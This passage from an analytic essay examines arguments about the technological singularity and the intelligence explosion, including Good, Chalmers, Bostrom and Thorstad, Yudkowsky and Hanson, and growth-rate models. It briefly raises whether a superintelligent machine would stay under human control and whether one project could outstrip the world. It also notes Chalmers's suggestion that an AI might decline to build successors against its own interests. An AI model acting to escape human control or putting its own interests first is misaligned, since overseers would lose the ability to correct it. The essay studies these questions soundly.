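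| Event horizon (Vinge) | Smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict what they will do, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds that improve intelligence can use the gains to improve it further | Each improvement leads to more than one other of similar size, and the process races to superintelligence |

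Yudkowsky says that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending the historical growth of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. A believer in the event horizon would reply that nobody can predict that far ahead, and a believer in the intelligence explosion would reply that the old trend would no longer hold, because the inventors would then think at the speed of electronics.

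Kurzweil's dates have the same problem. He predicts that machines will match people in 2029, then extrapolates for another sixteen years. If Vinge's strong claim is right, a date for anything after 2029 is worthless. If Good is right that a machine better than people at designing machines could design still better ones, it is unclear why the later progress should take so long. Kurzweil can reply that computers have helped to design their successors for decades, so the trend already includes this feedback. That is reasonable while people still do most of the research, but it is hard to see how data from that period could show what happens once they don't.

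The strong version of the event horizon is the least convincing of the three. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you can predict only if you play as well as it does. But a beginner can predict that Deep Blue will beat another beginner without predicting any of the moves. Similarly, if people knew a superintelligence's goals, they might foresee the result without knowing how the superintelligence would bring it about. Not knowing its goals would then be a bigger obstacle to prediction than its intelligence.

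Popular accounts often combine the schools. The host of *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002) told the audience that the word referred to both the rapid growth of technology and the idea that this growth would lead to a superhuman machine. This definition combines Kurzweil's growth curve with Vinge's superhuman machine but omits the disagreement over whether the curve can be used to predict what follows.

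Other people dismiss the whole subject as religion, which Yudkowsky jokingly calls a fourth meaning. One comment in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* more gently places the idea in a long tradition of hopes for human transcendence, which knowledge and skill are now supposed to fulfil instead of prayer. The comparison has some merit, especially where Kurzweil promises to defeat death, and it helps explain the idea's appeal, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could design a better machine.

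### How Kurzweil chose his milestones

Kurzweil supports his argument with a chart of major events, including the origin of life, the first mammals, the invention of writing and the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along them is a factor of ten. The points fall close to a straight line, which appears to show that major changes have been arriving faster and faster for billions of years.

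The list depends on what its author counts as an event, however. The computer and the personal computer get separate entries though they are only a few decades apart, while tens of millions of years of evolution may get none. The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that many of the early entries were arbitrary.

Kurzweil was accused of picking events to fit his line. In his 2005 book, he responded by plotting fifteen lists of events compiled by others, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They gave much the same line. This is a good reply to the charge, but all the lists could still share a bias, because everyone knows more about the recent past and finds it more important.

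This bias alone could produce a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Suppose that people remember one great event from each tenfold stretch of time, so their list has events 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which make a straight line on his chart even if equally important events really happened at a constant rate. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, pointed out in 2006 that such a chart always puts the singularity at about the time when someone draws it.

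The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected the data Kurzweil used for the fifteen lists, also disagreed with him about what they meant. Modis argued that natural growth follows S-curves and that the pace of change would eventually slow. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so a good fit to past data can't show which curve the pace of change is following.

Defenders of the trend have better evidence than the milestones. The economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 work Ord describes, found that the growth rates of population and the economy had risen substantially over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people. Estimates for the distant past are rough, but they support a long acceleration and don't depend on anyone's choice of great events. Such an acceleration can end, however. The growth rate of world population peaked in the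 1960s and has since fallen by more than half.

The growth in computing per dollar is the most solid part of Kurzweil's case because people can measure it, but it shows only that calculation became cheap. To predict a date for human-level intelligence, Kurzweil must also estimate how much calculation a brain does and assume that the software will be ready when the hardware is. Vinge had come to see the software assumption as the most likely point of failure.

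### How the dated predictions have done

In 1997 the science writer Damien Broderick also expected an unprecedented upheaval "around 2050, or maybe even 2030". The main dated predictions stood as follows in late 2026.

| Prediction | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Failed |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years | March 2023 | Failed |
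| Vinge: surprised if it comes before 2005 or after 2030 | 2005–2030 | Right about 2005, otherwise open |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 buys the computing power of a human brain | About 2020 | Failed by his own estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil: machines match human intelligence | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open, and only partly possible to score |
| Broderick: an unprecedented upheaval | About 2030–2050 | Too vague |

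Good's failed prediction counts against him less than it seems to, because he gave it only a probability of more than half. Vinge's two entries come from the same paragraph. He first wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive during the next thirty years, then noted that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years already, and gave the range of 2005 to 2030 so that nobody could keep moving the deadline. It is fairer to judge him by the range, which he still thought reasonable in 2003. His abstract, reproduced in The Decoder's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), is harder to score because in it he predicted only the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The chips and training methods of 2023 could be those means, but nobody could settle this until somebody had either built a superintelligence with them or shown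 that it was impossible.

The $1,000 prediction tests the trend in which Kurzweil was most confident. In his 2005 book, he estimated that the brain does about 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2020. A good graphics card at roughly that price in 2020 did about 3 × 10^13 standard operations per second, some 300 times fewer. Counting the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use would narrow the gap without closing it. AI developers reached high levels of computing anyway, largely by spending far more money on each model, which no one could predict from a chart of calculations per $1,000. Kurzweil's explanation would therefore be partly wrong even if machines do match people by 2029, as he predicted.

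Kurzweil's 2029 date looks much less eccentric than it did when he first gave it in 1999, though whether he proves right depends on the test. He has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass a Turing test, in which judges converse by text and can't reliably tell the computer from a person. Models have already passed easier versions. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The bet requires two-hour interviews, which give judges much more time to find a model's weak spots. Kurzweil's broader claim, that machines will match the whole "range and subtlety" of human intelligence, is more demanding than either test, and the uneven models of late 2026 did not meet it.

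Assessments of Kurzweil's general forecasting record depend heavily on who makes them. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong later had volunteers assess Kurzweil's predictions for the same year, and they rated fewer than half as true.

Outsiders could check whether people had computers connected to their brains in 2045. They would find it much harder to check whether machine intelligence was a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005, because nobody has a unit for measuring it.

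## Why might machines that design machines cause an intelligence explosion?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only three sentences of his 1965 paper. Written out as numbered steps, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. (This is true by definition.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
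4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.
5. The explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Most of the later dispute is about step 4, which Good calls unquestionable. He also attached a condition to step 6, quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge replied, in the essay reproduced by The Decoder, that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. Good nevertheless opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

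Step 3 is stronger than it looks. If people build the best machine they can, and it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than any they could build, and therefore better than itself.

But each machine can design a better successor without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than the people who built it, the second 5% more intelligent than the first, the third 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than those people. If every step added 10% instead, the 49th machine would be over a hundred times as intelligent as they are. Good's three sentences don't rule out the first pattern. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize his "unquestionably" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, because in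 their economic models the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some input runs short.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument so that opponents have to say which part they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, uses three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

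1. People will build AI before long, barring defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.

It follows that AI++ will exist before too long, unless a defeater intervenes. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his timetable is much slower than in most versions of the singularity.

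His main argument for premise 1 is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, ought to be able to produce it much faster. He also argues that the brain is a kind of machine, which people could eventually copy. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. The premise looks considerably more plausible now.

Premise 2 depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers points out that some ways of producing intelligence are hard to extend. Improving the act of conception doesn't produce cleverer babies, and a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is easier to extend because developers can improve the learning algorithm and keep training. Since today's models come from machine learning, this premise is also plausible. To reject it, someone would have to believe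 that intelligence has a ceiling at about the human level, or that people's ability to create intelligence stops at exactly that level.

Premise 3 is the intelligence explosion, and it rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people's best machine is 10% more intelligent than they are. According to the thesis, the best machine that it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best that people can design, which is the first machine itself. The same reasoning applies to the second machine, and so on. If each machine is δ times as intelligent as its designer, then after n generations

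intelligence ≥ δⁿ × the intelligence of the original designers

The thesis has to hold only long enough to reach AI++. If AI++ means a hundredfold gain and δ is 1.1, then 49 generations are enough. It also has to hold for only one kind of machine, provided people can build the first of that kind.

Measuring intelligence in percentages raises the problem of scale that Ord describes. Chalmers accepts that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he restricts it to scales that match people's intuitive sense of "far more intelligent". He also gives a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It assumes only that some ability, such as programming, helps to create systems with more of that ability. In this version, that ability would explode, and so would any other ability that rose with it.

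He lists three kinds of obstacle, and uses "defeater" only for the last.

- Structural obstacles would mean that no ability amplifies itself for long. People might be near the ceiling of possible intelligence, or unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink with each generation.
- Correlation obstacles would mean that one ability explodes but the ones people care about don't follow. A machine might become a fantastic programmer and remain mediocre at diplomacy.
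- Manifestation obstacles, the defeaters, would mean that people or machines could go further but don't. They might be prevented by a disaster or a lack of resources, or they might not want to.

A structural obstacle would make premise 3 false. Chalmers thinks shrinking gains are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. A correlation obstacle would still allow an explosion but make it matter less. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by letting AI improve quickly at the narrow skills that speed up AI research without improving nearly as much at other valuable work. Defeaters could prevent the explosion without undermining the argument, because its conclusion already makes an exception for them.

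Chalmers thinks that if something prevents an intelligence explosion, it will most likely be that people or machines don't want to continue. An AI+ might decide that building a successor was against its own interests. Governments might also ban the research, but when Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, their consensus was that the United States wouldn't, because a ban would make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

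### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's 2014 book describes the same process as a rate. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the formula as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit.

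As AI takes over the research, effort rises with the AI's intelligence. Whether this causes an explosion depends on how the difficulty changes. A machine that does all the work of improving itself, with effort equal to its intelligence, gains 0.1 a month, or 10%, when its intelligence is 1 and the difficulty is 10. The table shows the same machine once its intelligence has reached 10.

| Difficulty by then | Effort | Gain per month | Percentage gain per month |
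|---|---|---|---|
| Down to a tenth (1) | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Unchanged (10) | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Up tenfold (100) | 10 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Up a hundredfold (1,000) | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

Only the top row shows an explosion in the strong sense, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the difficulty stays the same, the machine's intelligence grows exponentially, at a steady 10% a month. In the bottom two rows, the percentage growth rate falls even though the machine becomes ten times as intelligent as it was at the start. The formula therefore helps organise the dispute but can't settle it.

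Bostrom expected the difficulty of improving an AI to stay low. In one of his models, according to Thorstad, an AI takes 7.5 months to double its intelligence, but reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at month 18. Thorstad finds Bostrom's reasons for expecting low difficulty much too weak to support this. Some are plausible ways to improve an AI, such as giving it more to read, but Bostrom gives no reason to think the gains would be large and sustained. Others more or less restate the conclusion, such as the suggestion that a single missing insight might trigger an intelligence explosion.

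Harris (2024), in *Summary*, describes one of Bostrom's reasons as the historical claim that roughly constant design effort has doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. But the effort wasn't constant. Companies and governments kept doubling the capacity of chips only by spending vastly more on research. If the effort had been constant, it would have produced twice as large a gain after each doubling, so the difficulty would have been halving each time. The top row of the table shows this pattern, in which an AI that added its own growing effort would produce an explosion.

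### One project or the whole economy?

Good wrote of "the first ultraintelligent machine" as though one would be enough. In a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson mainly debated whether a single project could pull ahead of the rest of the world combined, or whether progress would stay spread across many firms and tools.

Yudkowsky thought a single project could cause an intelligence explosion. He wrote that, past a critical point, self-improvement would reach superintelligence within weeks. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) treats this premise as representative of the view that the explosion would be fast. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies down if each fission sets off slightly fewer than one more on average,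 and grows exponentially if each sets off slightly more than one. An AI project might similarly look unremarkable until shortly before it far surpassed everyone else.

Yudkowsky also argued from human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees', and the changes in design took a few million years, a short time for evolution. Those changes led to language, science and trips to the moon. He concluded that fairly modest improvements to a mind can have enormous effects. He expected an AI to keep most of the benefit of its improvements, because they wouldn't easily work in other projects' AIs, which would have different designs.

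Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from a huge number of small tools, tricks and pieces of knowledge. Many people find these and sell them, publish them or fail to keep them secret, so a project that tried to make everything itself would fall behind others that traded. He pointed out that no single village or factory took over the world when economic growth jumped in the past. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry.

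Hanson still thought a similar jump might lead to an economy that doubled every month or so, probably after engineers learned to run copies of human brains on computers. His objection is therefore compatible with Good's step 4. He disputed the further assumption that one machine, or its owner, would get nearly all of the benefit.

The two men disagreed mainly about how much of intelligence comes from a few deep insights into the design of minds. Developments since then give some support to both. Today's models learn from the accumulated writing of millions of people, which fits Hanson's emphasis on knowledge. But a single model can do mathematics, write code and fill out forms, whereas Hanson had expected many specialised tools.

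The evidence so far supports Hanson on whether one project would pull ahead. In late 2026, the leading companies' models were within a few points of one another on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and China was only about seven months behind the United States.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people were still directing most of the research. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon has recently, a seven-month lead makes the leader a little under four times as capable as its rival. If the doubling time shrank to one month, the same lead would make it 128 times as capable. So a close race could turn into something like Yudkowsky's scenario even if no one's lead got longer, unless ideas also began to spread faster.

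### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad grants that AI may come close to human intelligence, and that it makes sense to speak of general intelligence in machines. He disputes the singularity hypothesis's claim about growth. As he defines it, the hypothesis requires AI's intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than people's.

His most general objection is that this is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often stops. A famous 1960 model that fitted the data quite well at the time predicted that world population would reach infinity by 2026. He also notes that ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even with a doubling every two years.

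The demand for extraordinary evidence lowers the probability that someone should give the conclusion before hearing the arguments for it. It isn't an objection to any particular premise, so it can weaken the case but not refute it. It is also a much stronger objection to Bostrom's 18 months than to Chalmers's timescale. If intelligence doubled every two years, Chalmers could be right without any acceleration, because twenty years is within the "decades" he allows for getting from AI+ to AI++.

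One commenter on Harris's summary asked what evidence would persuade Thorstad, short of the explosion itself. A reasonable answer is a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this effect is still too weak for progress to keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips, but they think it is getting stronger.

**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish go first, and the rest take longer and longer to catch. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that the problems themselves cause this decline, not the researchers, so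 machines would face it too.

This objection attacks the proportionality thesis. It would defeat premise 3 if it were strong enough, but falling productivity alone doesn't show that it is. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI replied to Harris's summary that standard economic models already assume strong diminishing returns and still predict accelerating growth if AI can do most economically useful work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, since anyone can overcome them by making stronger assumptions about growth, but that he wanted good arguments for those assumptions.

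The chip figures show how much depends on those assumptions. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity by about three million. Keeping up that pace required research effort to grow roughly eighteenfold. If the chips themselves had done the research, and their effort had grown in step with their capacity, it would have far exceeded what was needed and the doubling time would have shrunk. Diminishing returns stop the explosion only if useful research ability grows far more slowly than computing power.

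Chalmers supports proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He considers the difference in their design ability relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but designed no computers, so intelligence and design ability aren't the same thing.

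I'd expect most readers to side with Thorstad here.

The criticism removes Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis but doesn't show that the thesis is false. A commenter on Harris's summary offered a different reason to believe it, at least for the early steps. The commenter argued that humans are probably close to the least intelligent creatures that could design something smarter than themselves, so it would be odd if the gains ran out just above human level. That seems right, but it gives little reason to expect 49 generations of undiminished gains.

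**One slow part limits the speed of the whole process.** Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous but the remaining tenth can't go any faster, so the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Self-improvement has many parts, including physical ones like building chip factories, and a single part that can't be sped up is enough to slow it.

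This objection applies more to the words "soon after" in Chalmers's premises than to the rest of the premises. Commenters replied that researchers can often work around a shortage, for example by using more computing power to generate data when data is scarce. One added that the same reasoning would have ruled out superhuman chess programs, which bottlenecks didn't prevent. Even if the speed-up were limited to exactly tenfold, AI research would still do a decade's work in a year, so the objection weakens the case for a take-off in days much more than the case for one in years.

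**More computing power adds little intelligence.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, and found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

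If this is right, cheaper computing won't produce the growth that the proportionality thesis requires. But performance in chess and Go was measured by Elo score, so the same results also count as exponential growth in playing strength, as in Ord's chess example. Thorstad falls back on asking defenders to name a measure of intelligence on which the growth is explosive, and to explain why more intelligence on that measure would bring proportionally more design ability. Nobody in the exchange did so, which leaves the proportionality thesis open.

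**Experiments take time.** Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, models an agent that makes discoveries by choosing which ideas to test. Its intelligence is β, the probability that it picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction r of the ideas are good, so its chance of a useful test is

β + (1 − β) × r

A perfect chooser (β = 1) makes discoveries up to ten times as fast as one with β = 0.1 when good ideas are very rare, but no faster when every idea is good. Intelligence doesn't shorten the tests. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser took 9.4 units of time to finish in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one where each test took a hundred times as long.

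The tenfold cap comes partly from the model's assumptions that β can't exceed 1 and that the agent only chooses from the ideas it has. A real superintelligence might think of new ideas or invent a quicker test. The argument about waiting is more robust, but it mainly casts doubt on Good's later steps, in which the machine leaves people far behind and makes all further inventions. Luuk accepts that the delays are much weaker in purely digital work. Much of AI research is digital, so machines could improve one another quickly while new drugs still had to wait for clinical trials.

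## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

Self-improvement speeds up if each gain in ability brings more research power than the next gain requires, and otherwise it fades or holds steady. Researchers usually write this as one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is some measure of an AI system's ability, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. The constant k sets the initial pace, and the exponent r determines how the pace changes as A grows. Each time A doubles, dA/dt is multiplied by 2^r. Bostrom's formula is a looser version of the same idea, and the four rows of the table that illustrated it correspond to r = 2, 1, 0 and −1.

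Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.693 a year. A starts growing at a rate of 69.3% a year whatever the exponent, but the growth rates for different exponents soon diverge.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 2 years | 2.9 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 2.5 years | 3.5 | 5.7 | 56 |
| 2.8 years | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,142 |
| 5 years | 7.5 | 32 | No value |

An exponent of 1 gives exponential growth, with A doubling every year. With an exponent of 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. The system keeps improving, but by year five its growth rate has fallen to about 25% a year and is still falling.

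With an exponent of 1.5, the first doubling takes about ten months and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into about 2.9 years, for the same reason that 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1. A passes every finite value before that date, and on a graph its curve climbs towards a vertical line there, called a vertical asymptote. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic.

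In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) was surprised that an exponent of 2 produced a singularity, and then found that any exponent above 1 does. An exponent closer to 1 only delays it. With the same k, the singularity comes at about 14 years for an exponent of 1.1 and about 144 years for 1.01.

The 1960 model of world population that Thorstad cites was hyperbolic. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that its creators fitted the curve to two thousand years of data and dated the singularity to Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed without the population becoming infinite. Ord doubts that anyone who works on such models of AI believes ability will become infinite. The people who work on these models claim that a hyperbola might fit better than an exponential for a while, and because it climbs so steeply,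 ability could increase greatly even in a short time.

### Jones's model of research

The exponent is hard to estimate directly, so economists break it into parts. Most start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The other two symbols stand for obstacles.

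- λ measures duplicated effort. Two teams working at the same time may make the same discovery or get in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, doubling the level of technology raises dA/dt by 41%, so the percentage growth rate falls by 29%.

With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so growth fades. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to better technology supporting a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

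AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that A now measures how efficiently its software uses compute. The amount of AI labour is then the stock of compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency, A. Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

The extra λ appears because every gain in efficiency also adds to the research workforce. If compute stays fixed, the exponent is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 when λ is greater than β. In that case, the added researchers speed up discovery by more than the growing difficulty of ideas slows it.

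Alan Chan and colleagues, whose figures Li and colleagues borrow for illustration, put λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, for an exponent of 1.39. If AI's ability initially doubled every 4.5 months, the equation would then reach infinity in under 17 months. Li and colleagues warn against treating this as a forecast, and there is something odd about the inputs. Jones's argument about duplication implies that λ is at most 1, whereas a λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the exponent would be 0.99 and growth would fade. (A lower λ fitted to the same data would probably come with a lower β, so this isn't a correction, but it does show how little it takes to cross the line.)

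### More researchers or better ones?

The equation with 1 + λ − β models efficiency, not intelligence. Progress means running more AI researchers on the same chips, and they need not be cleverer than earlier ones. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion". Economists have good reason to model efficiency, since they can define it without agreeing on what intelligence is. Ord thinks their result is something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

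But treating all researchers as interchangeable can also make an explosion look too easy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that if only the total quantity of labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Hardly anyone believes this, and it is also doubtful that unlimited copies of today's models could do everything a human researcher can. Ord notes that unlimited compute might not help much in fields where no program can check the answers.

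Tadepalli, who works at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, replaces the single quantity A with two, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much output a unit of compute produces on those tasks. He assumes that the tasks are complements, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another.

An intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with almost no compute, but people still have to do the rest, and their speed limits overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but there are no more AI workers to do them, so the same compute has to be divided among more tasks.

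To find out whether they do, Tadepalli estimates how many times each side of the process doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A figure above 1 means that each doubling more than pays for the next. (These figures are ratios and not exponents like r, although the dividing line happens to be 1 for both.)

The figure for efficiency is 1.07, just above the threshold. He gets it by comparing growth in AI's efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold. The figure for capability is 3.45. It relies on his estimate, based on the lengths of the tasks in METR's test, that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. Real research projects may have more of their work in very long tasks, in which case each doubling would automate less.

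Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli therefore ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, and in 49% of them both figures exceeded 1. He says this is not the probability of an explosion. The 49% depends on the ranges he chose, and the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and any AI that is better than humans at judging what to study.

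Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Efficiency growth is also what researchers know least about, and estimates in Tadepalli's sources range from about 9% a year to more than tripling each year. METR recently found that time horizons are doubling faster than he assumed, but this would make little difference because capability is already above the threshold in most of his simulations.

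### Faster than exponential but never infinite

If the exponent is fixed, growth can't be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. This is partly an artifact of the equation, because a fixed exponent is a convenient assumption that may not hold in reality.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec supposed that computers produce the world's knowledge at a rate proportional to their total speed. Knowledge then grows exponentially if speed rises in proportion to knowledge, but there is a singularity if speed rises with the square of knowledge. He thought the square might be reasonable, because knowledge could both make each computer faster and increase the number of computers. He hadn't expected such a modest assumption to produce a singularity, and he couldn't work out what happened between the two cases.

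*Re: Hans Moravec* (Hanson, 1999) quotes the programmer Hal Finney, who had derived something similar but didn't trust it. Finney expected diminishing returns, along with losses from coordinating more and more computers and people. Jones's β and λ represent these two effects.

By 2003 Moravec had found an example in the gap, and Ord gives the simplest version of it:

dA/dt = A × log A

The percentage growth rate here is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches an asymptote. If time is in years and A starts at 2, it takes about eight months to reach 4, another eight to reach 16 and another eight to reach 256. Squaring A always takes the same time, however large A is, and no finite number of squarings makes it infinite. If the growth rate is (log A)² instead, each squaring takes half as long as the last, so A again reaches an asymptote.

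Mathematicians call growth at a rate proportional to A log A doubly exponential, and it is the kind of growth that Kurzweil preferred to a true singularity. Ord suggests that it might happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results, with output proportional to log A. Multiplying the number of researchers by the output of each then gives A log A. He admits that this would happen only under narrow conditions, and that duplicated effort or ideas becoming harder to find could easily prevent it.

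The example also shows how much the technical definitions of "intelligence explosion" differ. Chan and colleagues use the term for AI-driven progress that packs years of advances into months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for ability that becomes infinite in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" when the growth rate rises with the level of technology without anyone adding people or compute. Tadepalli defines a software-driven explosion as such an acceleration, but his formal version also requires every 1% gain in A to raise the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage. A log A doesn't meet this requirement, because the percentage falls towards zero as A grows.

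| Definition | Progress at a steady ten times the old speed | dA/dt = A log A | dA/dt = kA^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' explosion | Yes | Yes, eventually | Yes |
| Cunningham and colleagues' self-sustaining acceleration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tadepalli's software-driven explosion | No | No | Yes |
| Cunningham and colleagues' explosion | No | No | Yes, on paper |

An intelligence explosion in the strictest sense almost certainly can't happen, because something will stop any real process before it reaches infinity. Someone who denies that there will be an "intelligence explosion" may therefore be ruling out only this strict version. Genewein and colleagues note that "Singularity" is similarly ambiguous, because people also use it for rapid take-offs that have no mathematical singularity.

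### Generation time

The equations so far assume that an AI gets better at research continuously and uses each gain immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and argues that it matters more than the size of the improvements.

If A grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², starting from A = 2 with time in years, it reaches infinity in six months. If the improvements instead arrive once a year, adding A² each time, A goes from 2 to 6, then to 42, then to 1,806, and after four years it is 3,263,442. This is extremely fast, but A is still finite after any number of years, because each of the finitely many rounds adds a finite amount.

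The doubling time in this example keeps shrinking, from 7.6 months in the first round to roughly five weeks in the fourth. A shrinking doubling time therefore isn't enough for an asymptote. The rounds themselves have to get shorter, without limit and quickly enough.

Ord states this as a theorem. Let T_n be the length of the nth round and ΔA_n the amount that A gains in it. Then

A reaches a singularity if and only if Σ T_n is finite and Σ ΔA_n = +∞

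Infinitely many rounds of self-improvement must fit into a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps. The gains must also add up to more than any limit, which he calls the boundlessness condition. Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other.

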